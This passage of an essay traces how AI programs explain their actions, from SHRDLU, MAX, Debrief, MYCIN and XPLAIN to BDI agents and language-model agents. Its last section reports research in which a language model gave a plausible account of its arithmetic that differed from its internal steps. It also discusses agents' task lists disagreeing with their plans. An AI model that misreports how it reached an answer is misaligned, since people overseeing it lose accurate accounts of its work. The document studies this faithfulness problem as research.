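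John Searle's objection would apply however large SHRDLU's world was. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a room, following rules for matching Chinese symbols. The answers pass for a Chinese speaker's, but the person doesn't understand any of them. Searle says his argument applies to SHRDLU. The person in the room could follow SHRDLU's reason links by hand and produce the sentence for "To get rid of it" without knowing that it was about a pyramid. Some critics reply that the whole system understands, even if the person doesn't. Searle answers that the person could memorise all the rules and still understand no Chinese.

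Even if Searle is right, the answers from his room could be faithful. The links would still have come from the goals that led the program to move the pyramid, and the person following them would still reach the right goal. An explanation of why the hand moved can be true even if the program giving it doesn't understand motives. Winograd's evidence supports the claim that SHRDLU kept track of its goals and could report them, but it doesn't show that the program understood them as motives.

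## MAX and Debrief: two other agents that explained past actions

SHRDLU kept a reason for every event it recorded, but it recorded only some of its goals and none of its failures. Two later programs got their reasons in other ways. MAX, a Stanford program from 1974, recorded nearly every movement it made and a reason for each. Debrief, which explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots in the 1990s, stored the situations in which a pilot made its decisions during a mission, but not the reasons. When someone asked for a reason, Debrief ran the decision again.

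### MAX's historic database

In *Memory Model for a Robot*, Perkins (1974) gave the program MAX a version of Winograd's blocks world so that readers could compare it with SHRDLU. He tested MAX on all the questions in Winograd's sample conversation and added 22 of his own. MAX could not read English, so Perkins typed each question in a fixed format and added the English versions to the printed conversation later. This let him concentrate on the program's memory.

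MAX had two databases. One described the present scene, with a list of properties for each object. The other, the historic database, was a single numbered list that Perkins called the Grapevine. It held commands, questions, answers, actions, reasons and steps MAX had only imagined, in the order MAX added them. The published conversation has 67 numbered exchanges and produced 756 entries.

Each entry starts with its type, such as COM for a command, ACT for an action or REAS for a reason. Most entries then give an action, its subject and its object. These are the entries for grasping the small green pyramid while building the stack:

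```
152  ACT:CAUSED_BY HAND(MAX)↑GRASP/HAND(MAX)/BLOCK(B7)
153  REAS:ACHIEVE↑OFFOF/BLOCK(B7)/BLOCK(B5)
```

MAX numbered its blocks differently from SHRDLU, so B7 is the green pyramid and B5 is the small red cube. Entry 152 records that the hand grasped the pyramid, and entry 153 gives the reason, which was to get the pyramid off the red cube.

The reason for an action is the next entry in the list, and entry 152 contains no pointer to entry 153. The reason describes something to achieve, and a later ACT entry records achieving it in the same terms. Unlike SHRDLU's reason links, the reason doesn't point to the larger event, so MAX had to search the list for the matching action to go up the goal tree.

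### Seven "why" questions

In MAX's version of the conversation, the person asks when it first picked up the green pyramid and then asks "why" seven times. The table shows the entries MAX used for each answer.

| Question | Action | Reason in the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | 152: grasp the green pyramid | 153: to get it off the red cube |
| "Why did you clear off that cube?" | 157: get the pyramid off the red cube | 158: to put the red cube on the green cube |
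| "Why did you do that?" | 160: let go of the pyramid | 161: to move the hand to the red cube |
| "Why?" | 162: move the hand to the red cube | 163: to grasp the red cube |
| "Why did you do that?" | 164: grasp the red cube | 165: to move the red cube |
| "Why did you do that?" | 166: move the red cube | 167: to put it on the green cube |
| "Why did you do that?" | 168: put the red cube on the green cube | 169: the person's command |

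The first two answers match SHRDLU's, but the third answers the wrong question. MAX had just said that it cleared the red cube to put it on the green cube, so "that" in "Why did you do that?" should have referred to putting it there. Instead, MAX gave its reason for letting go of the pyramid, which was to move its hand from one set of coordinates to another.

The mistake happened because Perkins typed the question in a form that made MAX look for an action within two entries of the reason it had just given. The only action there was letting go of the pyramid. Four answers later, MAX again gave putting the red cube on the green cube as a reason, and the person again asked, "Why did you do that?" This time MAX replied, "Because you ask me to." The reply was different because the search started further down the list.

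From the third answer on, the person's questions moved forward in time instead of up the goal tree. MAX let go of the pyramid, moved its hand, grasped the red cube, moved the cube and put it down. Since each step made the next one possible, the replies still sound like purposes.

Some of the stored reasons are also less informative than they could be. According to Perkins, MAX's procedure for grasping an object calls one procedure to empty the hand and another to move the hand into place. MAX let go of the pyramid so that it could grasp the red cube, but the stored reason is only the next movement. MAX recorded that it placed the green cube as part of stacking, but for placing the red cube it recorded only the person's command. Unlike SHRDLU, MAX therefore could not give stacking the blocks as a reason when asked about the red cube.

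### What MAX could answer and SHRDLU could not

SHRDLU replied "I don't know" when the person asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid. MAX answered no, because a block with a pointed top does not support any object. Like SHRDLU, MAX first looked for an example and found none. It then tried to put one pyramid on another in an imaginary copy of the scene, and the procedure that looks for empty spots recorded why it had failed.

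MAX also recorded this kind of failure differently from a lack of room. When it later built a tower, the same procedure failed because the free area on a green cube was too small, and MAX recorded that as the reason.

MAX stored such reasons for what Perkins calls self-debugging. He worried, as Winograd had, that large programs become too complicated for anyone to understand or extend, so he made each procedure check its input. If a procedure found a mistake or failed to do its job, it added the reason to the Grapevine and reported the failure to the procedure that had called it. The failure usually passed all the way up the chain of calls, and MAX printed the reason. MAX could deal with the problem itself in only a few special cases, so the programmer still had to do the actual debugging. Perkins writes, without giving figures, that the checks took slightly more time to program but greatly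 reduced the time he spent debugging.

MAX also recorded smaller steps than SHRDLU. When the person asked how it built the stack, SHRDLU listed six steps and left out moving the green pyramid. MAX listed fifteen, including each step of moving the pyramid out of the way. It had stored every grasp, so it didn't need a theorem to infer one afterwards. MAX picked up the green pyramid twice. It gave the later occasion when asked "when" it did so, and the earlier one when asked when it "first" did so.

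MAX could also explain how it would do something. When asked how it would build a pile of red, green and blue blocks, it built the pile in its imaginary scene and listed twelve steps, each beginning "I would". MAX marked entries for imagined actions with the word THOUGHT to distinguish them from actions it had carried out. The printed theorem for SHRDLU's inferred events adds no such mark.

More entries did not always lead to better answers. When the person asked about picking up superblock, the name for the big red block in this conversation, MAX replied that it had done so while picking up the big red block called superblock. SHRDLU had a rule to avoid answers like this. MAX also couldn't have explained why it used a green cube in the stack when the person would have accepted a pyramid. The entry for the command includes both alternatives, but no later entry records a reason for choosing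 the cube.

### Returning to an earlier scene

MAX recorded only the differences between its imaginary scene and the real one. For each property that differed, it stored both values in the same place, with the imagined value to the left of a separator and the real value to the right. For example, the red cube could be holding the red pyramid in the imaginary scene and the green pyramid in the real one. To leave the imaginary scene, MAX deleted the values on the left. The work and memory this method took depended on how much had changed, so a large database did not make it slower.

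MAX used the same method for questions about the past. To find out what the red cube had supported before it was cleaned off, MAX undid its later moves one by one in the imaginary scene and then looked at the result. This took 2.5 seconds. The seven "why" answers needed only a search of the list, and none took more than 0.3 seconds.

Near the end of the conversation, the person asked how many blocks other than pyramids were to the left of the box when MAX picked up superblock. By then, the person had told MAX to remove two green cubes and add several new objects, which SHRDLU could not have done. To return to the earlier scene, MAX had to remove the new objects and restore the cubes from descriptions it had saved in the Grapevine. It correctly answered five after 14.8 seconds, having added 202 entries for the steps it retraced.

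The conversation and its running times are the only evaluation in Perkins's report. He didn't measure how often MAX's answers were correct or report a trial in which other people chose the questions.

### How Debrief reran a decision

Debrief worked with TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft in military training exercises. Users of these simulations needed to know whether the simulated pilots behaved as human pilots would. Johnson (1994) points out in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* that this is hard to judge by watching, because a pilot's behaviour depends on how it assesses the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment.

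TacAir-Soar ran on Soar, which is both an architecture for building agents and a theory of human thinking. A Soar agent has a state, a set of attributes and their values, and repeatedly selects an operator to apply to it. An operator can be an action, such as using weapons, or a piece of reasoning, such as concluding that an aircraft is hostile. If-then rules control which operators the agent selects. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical TacAir-Soar run, so a full trace would have been long and mostly programming detail.

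In Johnson's example, a pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. After the mission, Debrief displays a summary. The user selects the statement that the pilot started using its weapons and asks for an explanation. Debrief then works as follows:

1. It recalls the situation. During the mission, it listed each decision that the developers had marked as explainable, together with any attributes that had changed since the last one. It uses these to rebuild the pilot's state at the time.
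2. It runs the decision again. It disconnects a copy of the pilot's decision-making from the simulator, so that nothing flies or fires, and checks that the pilot chooses to use its weapons.
3. It varies the situation. It removes one attribute at a time and repeats the decision. If the pilot now chooses something else, that attribute mattered. If the attribute stands for something complex, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief also removes its features one by one.

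For the decision to use weapons, this took seven reruns with altered states. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and the other five showed which of its features did. It mattered, for example, that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had chosen a path to intercept it. Debrief also reported that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft to get closer.

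The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief looks for the point in the mission when the belief first appeared, then removes it to see which operator puts it back. Here, it answers that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically, and had confirmation from the surveillance plane.

Soar saves the results of its problem-solving as new rules, called chunks. Once Debrief has explained one decision to use weapons, it can use these chunks to explain similar decisions without rerunning them, so some of its later explanations come from what it learned about earlier decisions.

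When asked why it had moved the green pyramid, SHRDLU gave a purpose: "To get rid of it." To explain the same move, Debrief would have restored the scene and the command, then planned the stack again without the pyramid on the red cube. In the new plan, the program would have left the pyramid alone, so Debrief would have answered that the pyramid was standing on a cube that had to go on the stack. Debrief's method is better suited to contrastive questions, because it tests what would have changed the decision.

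### How a stored reason or a rerun can mislead

A stored reason dates from the time of the action, but the program can report only what somebody designed it to store. MAX stored a reason for letting go of the pyramid, but not the most useful one, and it could not detect this. If Perkins had attached the wrong reason to a procedure, MAX would have given that reason every time.

Debrief can partly check a rebuilt situation by seeing whether the pilot makes the same decision in it. If the decision is different, something must be missing or wrong. This can happen because Debrief saves the state only after the pilot has selected an operator, and the operator may already have changed the state. Debrief then recalls the previous state and looks for a combination of the two in which the pilot would make the original decision. That combination may still differ from the state the pilot was actually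 in, so an explanation based on it could be wrong.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the rebuilt state is complete either. The developers specify which attributes Debrief records. If they leave out the one that led to the original decision, the pilot may still make the same decision for another reason, and Debrief will report that reason.

The tests in altered situations can miss reasons that mattered. Suppose two separate reports each show that an aircraft is hostile, and either would be enough for the pilot to attack. Removing either report alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. By this test neither report mattered, although the pilot would not have attacked without at least one of them.

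Johnson describes further difficulties. Debrief may miss a reason that depends on something being absent, because Soar can't always trace such conditions. Developers can get around this by storing an explicit value, such as "unknown", for missing information. The pilot may also respond to a missing attribute by working it out again, or it may get stuck in a situation that makes no sense. Debrief has to recognise both cases so it doesn't mistake them for real alternatives.

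A rerun could also have recovered some of what SHRDLU didn't store. Suppose SHRDLU had put the green pyramid on the blue block because the table was full. Planning the move again from the same scene would have repeated the failed attempt to use the table, as long as no choices were random. MAX could already restore an earlier scene and simulate carrying out commands. But in the published conversation, it never used these abilities together to replan a past action and find the reason for it.

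### The trial with fighter pilots

Johnson reports that US Naval Reserve fighter pilots took part in evaluations meant to guide Debrief's further development. He writes that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and for building confidence in it. But he doesn't give the number of participants or any scores, or describe a comparison with pilots who worked without Debrief. The participants often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added the questions about beliefs.

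The participants could test plausibility by judging whether a reason made sense for a fighter pilot. Johnson could have tested faithfulness by comparing Debrief's answers with the conditions of the rules that fired during the mission, but he reports no such comparison. His figures describe the size of the system, which had more than 1,700 rules, could describe or explain 66 types of event, and had a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases.

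Johnson intended Debrief to work with other systems, whatever their subject. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, objected that it was tied to the kind of AI that controlled the pilots. They also described a case that would be difficult for any program that explains itself. A team of simulated soldiers throws a grenade into a room before entering. If the programmers made this a fixed step in a procedure, the system has no representation of why the soldiers do it. A record like MAX's could show that the grenade came before the entry, and a rerun could show that the soldiers throw it whenever they are in position outside a room, but neither could give the purpose.

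## What an accurate trace leaves out: MYCIN, XPLAIN and training agents

The programmers who made the simulated soldiers throw a grenade before entering a room presumably knew why soldiers do this, but they didn't put the reason in the program. Builders of medical programs had run into the same problem in the 1970s. Their programs could accurately report which rules they had used, but couldn't explain why those rules were good. These reports came from a trace, which is a record of the steps a program took. A trace can be complete without including a justification, which is an account of why a rule or method is good.

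### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections. It asked about the patient and the laboratory results, worked out which organisms were probably responsible, and recommended drugs. Most of its medical knowledge was in if-then rules. Rule 009, for example, concludes that an organism is probably Neisseria if it is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test). Each conclusion has a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports it, which is 0.8 in Rule 009.

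Like SHRDLU, MYCIN worked from goals to subgoals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. If a rule had a condition that MYCIN knew nothing about, finding out became a subgoal, and MYCIN tried more rules or asked the doctor. MYCIN recorded this work in a "history tree", which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. For each goal, the tree listed any question MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried, including which ones had failed and why.

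When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then went up the tree to the goal that the question served and displayed the rule connecting the two. Typing WHY again went up another level. HOW went down the tree to show how MYCIN had established something or was going to. In the example consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types four commands before answering.

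| Command | What MYCIN displays |
|---|---|
| WHY | It wants to find the organism's category. By Rule 037, a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without air probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if the patient did not catch it in hospital (0.8). |
| WHY | It wants the category in order to find the organism's identity. By Rule 003, the organism could be any member of its category that matches it in its need for air (0.9). |
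| HOW 1.3 (how did it know about the need for air?) | Rule 027 gave 0.8 for growing with or without air and 0.2 for growing only without it. |
| HOW 1.1 (how did it know the result of the stain?) | The doctor had said so, in answer to question 11. |

When asked "why", SHRDLU explained an action it had already taken, whereas MYCIN explained a question it was still asking. A reason link in SHRDLU led only to a larger goal, but MYCIN showed the doctor the rule as well as the goal, so the doctor could see what difference their answer would make.

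MYCIN generated the wording of its explanations from the rules themselves. Its programmers built the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English. MYCIN could misdescribe a rule only if one of the templates was wrong, whereas Winograd could have mislabelled a theorem in SHRDLU.

MYCIN could also use its record of failures. Asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it replied that only Rule 033 could have led to that conclusion, and that the rule required a round organism. Asked why it didn't think the organism was round, it said that the organism was definitely a rod. SHRDLU, which kept no record of failed goals, could not have answered either question. (The published diagram of a history tree seems to contain a mistake about a failure. It shows Rule 009 failing at its first condition, the staining result, which was true of this organism. The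 rule should have failed at the second, which requires a round shape.)

### The tetracycline rule

A doctor might want to know what catching an infection in hospital has to do with the family an organism belongs to. Typing WHY again would not have helped, because MYCIN treated every WHY as a question about the next goal up. Randall Davis, who developed this part of the program, had already pointed out that it did not contain the knowledge needed to answer WHY in any other sense.

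The gap became a practical problem when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to teach medical students with the program's rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, gives this rule as an example: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic, and the reasoning behind the rule goes roughly like this:

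```
tetracycline in a young child
→ the drug binds in the growing bones
→ the teeth discolour
→ this is an undesirable change to the body
→ don't give tetracycline
```

MYCIN had only the first and last lines. It could follow the rule correctly and report truthfully that it had done so, but searching its history tree could not have revealed the effect on teeth. This omission matters most when deciding whether to make an exception. A doctor treating a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection and no other suitable drug would need to know that the drawback was discoloured teeth.

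The people who supplied the rules may not have been thinking of these steps either. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or could explain it only slowly and tentatively. They didn't need to go through the steps for each patient, since the steps were always the same, but students needed them, if only to remember the rule.

A justification can also be useful even if it is false. Medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the sign is still a good one. MYCIN could have used a rule based on this sign and reported it accurately, whichever explanation a teacher gave for it.

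A justification also has no obvious stopping point. Someone could ask how tetracycline binds in bone, and the answer would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, and that few would go on to ask why people don't want black teeth. He describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating them to the general course of an infection. Its explanation for a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user according to how complex and important the information was.

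MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it asked about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. An accurate explanation of that order would have been that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. In other cases the order had a purpose that the rule did not state. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there because children are seldom alcoholics, and it kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was one. But MYCIN displayed both conditions in the same way, so a doctor could easily have mistaken the patient's age for medical evidence.

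Clancey had thought of a justification as objective documentation that a rule was correct, but ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he preferred to call it a "design rationale". It should describe what had been wrong with the previous version of the model, given how people used it. He thought people could find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed. This makes a justification harder to check than a trace, which only has to match what the program did.

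### XPLAIN and the digitalis dose

Clancey tried to recover the reasons for rules that people had already written. William Swartout, at MIT, started with the reasons and had a computer write the program from them. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an ordinary medical program to a cook who may bake an excellent cake from a recipe but can't justify the recipe, because he doesn't know what the baking powder is for.

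Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Advisor, an earlier MIT program whose ability to explain itself he had helped develop. Digitalis is a heart drug whose effective dose is not far below its toxic dose, so the program reduced the dose for patients likely to be especially sensitive to it. It produced explanations by translating its own code, and traces of running it, into English. Swartout groups Winograd's program with others that explain themselves this way.

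If a doctor asked why the old advisor needed the patient's calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This reply follows a goal tree, as SHRDLU's answers did, but doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask their questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program contained the step that reduced the dose but not this reason for it.

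His new system, XPLAIN, had two stores of medical knowledge. The domain model held facts about what causes what, such as a student might learn from a textbook. The domain principles were general methods for treating patients. A part of the system called the Writer combined the two to produce the program that advised doctors, and saved each step of the derivation. For the part of the program that anticipates poisoning, it worked like this:

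1. The Writer has the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity. It finds a principle for anticipating the toxicity of any drug.
2. The principle says what to look for: a finding in the patient that can cause a dangerous change which too much of the drug can also cause.
3. The Writer searches the domain model for such findings. High calcium and low potassium both match. Each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis does the same.
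4. The principle also gives a method, which is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise leave it alone. The Writer makes one copy of this method for calcium and one for potassium.
5. The Writer decides what should happen if a patient has both. It checks that neither finding causes the other and that their effects at least add up. It then puts the two steps one after the other, so that each can reduce the dose. Each step multiplies the dose by a number below one, since repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.

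In a printed example, the patient's calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, and potassium is not low. The program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. If potassium had also been low, and its multiplier had been 0.8 too, the dose would have been 0.16.

When a doctor asks this program why it asks for the potassium level, it explains that low potassium and increased digitalis both make the heart more likely to develop the dangerous rhythm, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium.

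This justification also comes from a trace, one that records how the Writer produced the program. The fact about calcium appears in the answer because the Writer used it to create the calcium step. If somebody deleted that fact and ran the Writer again, the step would disappear along with its explanation. If Swartout had instead typed a medical reason beside each step, somebody might later have changed a step and forgotten to update its reason.

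Writing down the reasons also exposed an error. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, the old advisor accurately reported that it had set the dose-reduction factor to 0.67, but this step was medically wrong. When Swartout tried to state the medical knowledge behind the step, myxedema didn't meet the conditions for combining it with the other sensitivities. He checked the medical literature and found that it shouldn't count as a sensitivity at all. Myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, and the program should have allowed for this when calculating how fast the drug leaves the body.

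XPLAIN could not have caught a mistake in the domain model, because it took the model's facts as given. It also could not explain the checks in the fifth step, although Swartout recognised that whether two effects add up is a medical question. The printed answers include no reason for setting the multiplier at 0.8. XPLAIN rewrote only parts of the Digitalis Advisor. Swartout judged its explanations to be better by comparing the printed answers, without a trial in which doctors used both versions.

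The method also takes a lot of work. Swartout had planned to record the derivations by hand because he expected automatic programming to be too difficult. He came to suspect that a system with enough knowledge to understand and explain a program would have most of what it needed to write it.

### Why clear a cube before lifting it?

SHRDLU accurately reports that it cleaned off the red cube to put it on a green one, but it doesn't explain why the pyramid had to come off first. Winograd knew why and wrote the step into the theorem for grasping, much as a doctor might have given MYCIN the tetracycline rule.

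A justification in the style of XPLAIN would need some facts about the blocks world and a general principle:

| Part of the justification | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact about the hand | It takes hold of an object at the centre of its top surface. |
| Fact about objects | An object standing on the cube can cover that spot. |
| Principle | If something would prevent an action and the program can remove it, the program should do that first. |
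| Step that follows | Clear the top of the cube before grasping it. |

A program could use these to answer that its hand grasps a cube by the middle of its top, and that the pyramid was in the way.

This doesn't quite justify Winograd's theorem, which removes everything from the cube, even a small object in a corner that leaves the middle free. The other reason to remove that object is that it would lose its support when the cube moved. A real object might fall off or travel with the cube, but nothing falls in SHRDLU's simulation, so the object would presumably have stayed in mid-air. The two reasons would lead to different theorems, since the first alone would allow the program to leave the corner object where it was. Nobody could tell from SHRDLU's record which reason Winograd had in mind.

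In the sample conversation, "To clean off the red cube" sounds complete because anybody who has moved a stack of things can supply the missing justification. The same kind of answer from the old advisor leaves an obvious gap, because a doctor may not know how calcium affects a patient on digitalis.

### Which level of the goal tree do people prefer?

A trace can also contain several true answers to the same question. SHRDLU always gave the nearest recorded goal, but it could have named the goal above that one, or the fact that made the action necessary. Around 2010, researchers in the Netherlands asked people which kind of answer they found most useful.

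They worked with agents that play the other people in a training exercise, such as members of a firefighting team. The agents have a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which is based on beliefs, goals and plans. Each agent has a goal tree, and its beliefs determine when it takes up a subgoal. An agent explains its actions with the same goals and beliefs that produced them, so it doesn't have to rerun a decision as Debrief did.

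*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, compares three studies. The participants in the first, from 2009, were navy instructors. Those in the second, *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010), knew nothing about firefighting. The third, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010), was about making pancakes, so that the participants could count as experts.

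| Task | Participants | What they did | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting a fire on a ship | 8 navy instructors | Played a 20-minute scenario, explained 12 actions, then chose among four explanations of each | A goal, in about three-quarters of choices |
| Fighting a fire in a house | 20 people new to the task | Read about the scenario and chose among four explanations of 16 actions | The belief directly behind the action, in about 64% of choices |
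| Making pancakes | 30 people who knew how | Rated explanations of 11 actions from 1 to 5, with 10 people for each type of explanation | The goal directly above the action, by a small margin |

The newcomers' choices depended on the type of action. If the agent did something only under certain conditions, they chose the belief that the condition held 97% of the time. If it picked one of several alternatives, they chose the belief 85% of the time. But if the action was one step in a fixed sequence, they chose the goal above it slightly more often than the belief, 43% to 34%. This makes sense, since the belief behind such a step is often only that the previous step is finished.

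Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers find beliefs harder to guess than goals, while experts think more about the overall purpose. This may explain the different results, but so may the different tasks in the three studies and the pancake study's use of ratings instead of choices.

In the pancake study, participants rated the usefulness of explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, which has a midpoint of 3. The average scores were about 3.0 for the goal above the action, 2.6 for the belief and 2.3 for the cook's next action, so even the preferred explanations were only moderately useful to these participants. Harbers and colleagues describe the best scores as not low but not very high either, though they compare them with an average of 2.5. Each of the preferred explanations contained a single goal or belief, and when the participants could pick their own from the cook's goal tree, they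 often took one of each.

Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend explaining an action by the goal directly above it and the belief behind it. SHRDLU would say that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, because the pyramid was standing on the red cube. They make an exception when the nearest goal adds nothing. If an agent cycles to the shop, it is better to say that it wants to buy ingredients than that it wants to go to the shop. They also point out that two agents can behave identically but give different explanations, because their designers arranged the goals differently.

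All the explanations came from the agents' own goals and beliefs, so the participants were choosing among answers that were already faithful. As one improvement, Harbers and colleagues suggest making the explanations more informative by giving agents extra background beliefs that are always true and don't affect what the agent does. Such a belief could supply a justification, but the explanation would be less faithful, because a designer would have added the belief by hand and the agent would have behaved the same without it. In XPLAIN, by contrast, the medical facts had produced the steps they justified.

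The three studies examined which explanations people considered useful, but did not test whether trainees learned more from them. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, compared giving explanations with giving none, and extended BDI agents to answer contrastive questions. These answers can omit whatever the two alternatives share. An explanation of why an agent cycled to the shop instead of driving, for example, need not mention the ingredients. Winikoff found that contrastive answers were significantly shorter.

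He found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and some that these answers increased their trust, sense of understanding and confidence that the system was correct. These measure how people felt about the system, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation might raise them too. More surprisingly, explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. SHRDLU gave only one reason per question, so the person could have stopped asking after "To get rid of it."

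## Language-model agents asked to explain what they did

SHRDLU, MYCIN and the training agents worked from goals or rules that people had written and named. The main part of a language-model agent is instead a large neural network that developers trained to predict text, and it contains no labelled goals like SHRDLU's #GET-RID-OF. The software around the network turns some of the text it produces into tool calls, which run commands, edit files or search the web. When a person asks such an agent why it did something, it usually gives a fluent and sensible answer. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether the answer is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what produced the action.

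### The log of tool calls

Most agent software keeps a log. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, defines the record of a run like this:

```
o0, (r1, a1, o1), (r2, a2, o2), ...
```

Here `a` is an action, `o` is what the agent observed afterwards, and `r` is any reasoning the agent wrote down at that step. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that logs can include messages between agents.

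Suppose an agent of this kind controls SHRDLU's blocks, and a person asks it to put the little red cube on a green cube. Its log might contain these entries:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look()` | The green pyramid is on the red cube |
| 2 | `move(green pyramid, table)` | Done |
| 3 | `move(red cube, green cube)` | Done |

An agent's log of tool calls is much like SHRDLU's event list. It contains enough to answer questions about what the agent did and when, and often how, by listing the calls that followed the request. It is a better record in one respect, because the software can also log failed calls.

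But the entries have no WHY property. A reader would guess that the agent moved the pyramid to free the red cube, and would probably be right. The agent might instead have learned to tidy away small objects before stacking anything, which would produce the same log. In that case, it would have moved the pyramid even if the pyramid had been somewhere else.

A developer could require the agent to write a reason with every call. The log would then look like MAX's, with a reason beside each action, but the network would have written both. SHRDLU moved the pyramid because a goal ran a theorem, whereas the network might have made the same call after writing a different reason, or none.

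Some coding agents also keep a task list, which looks even more like a goal tree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 535 sessions where the agent had both a task list and prose plans, the two agreed poorly, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was partly because agents usually wrote the task list early, in terms of the person's request, and the prose plans later, in terms of the code. Both could be accurate at different levels, but a program that took its reasons from the task list would often give different answers from one that used the prose.

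One kind of link in these logs is known to be causal. A main agent can call a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own instructions, to do part of its work. The subagent would not have run without that call, so the log shows why it ran, much as a SHRDLU reason link would. The log doesn't show why the main agent delegated the work, or why either agent made any other call.

### How a model answers "why did you do that?"

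SHRDLU answered "why" by following a stored link. A language model writes a new piece of text, as follows:

1. The software adds the question to the text the model is working from, which may include the request, the tool calls and their results.
2. The network processes this text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. The software picks a token, often partly at random, and adds it to the text.
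4. The second and third steps repeat until the answer is complete.

The model produced its tool calls in the same way. If the log is still part of the text, the model can infer a purpose from it, as any reader could. The model would probably answer "To get rid of it" whether or not a goal like that had led to the move.

The model may have information that an outside reader lacks. When it processes a new token, it also uses numerical values it calculated for earlier tokens, including those that led up to the tool call, so some information about what led to the call could reach the answer. However, ordinary training on text doesn't require the answer to use this information, and the values are lost if the software replaces the earlier text with a summary.

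The random picks also complicate contrastive questions. Suppose the model assigned a 60% probability to putting the pyramid on the table and 40% to putting it on the blue block, and the software then picked the table. A full answer to "Why the table?" would have to mention chance, but the model would be more likely to write that the table had more room.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59 with a trace of its internal steps. The model did the addition without writing any working. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network from components called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features affected which others.

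The model turned out to use two paths at once:

```
36 + 59
├── rough size: about 36 plus about 60 → about 92
└── last digit: ends in 6 plus ends in 9 → ends in 5
    Combined → 95
```

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced how the model reached 95 in this conversation and found the same two paths, so it had not switched methods in anticipation of the question.

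The explanation is plausible because carrying the 1 is a correct way to add. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that no text described. Nisbett and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about people, who often explained their choices by citing the usual causes.

The trace could have been wrong too, because it came from a substitute for the real network. The researchers therefore tested it by changing features in the original model. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model completes certain academic citations. In one citation, the model predicted the year by adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding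 two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

This is good evidence for the last-digit path, but it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their methods. The researchers write that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

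### Hints that changed an answer

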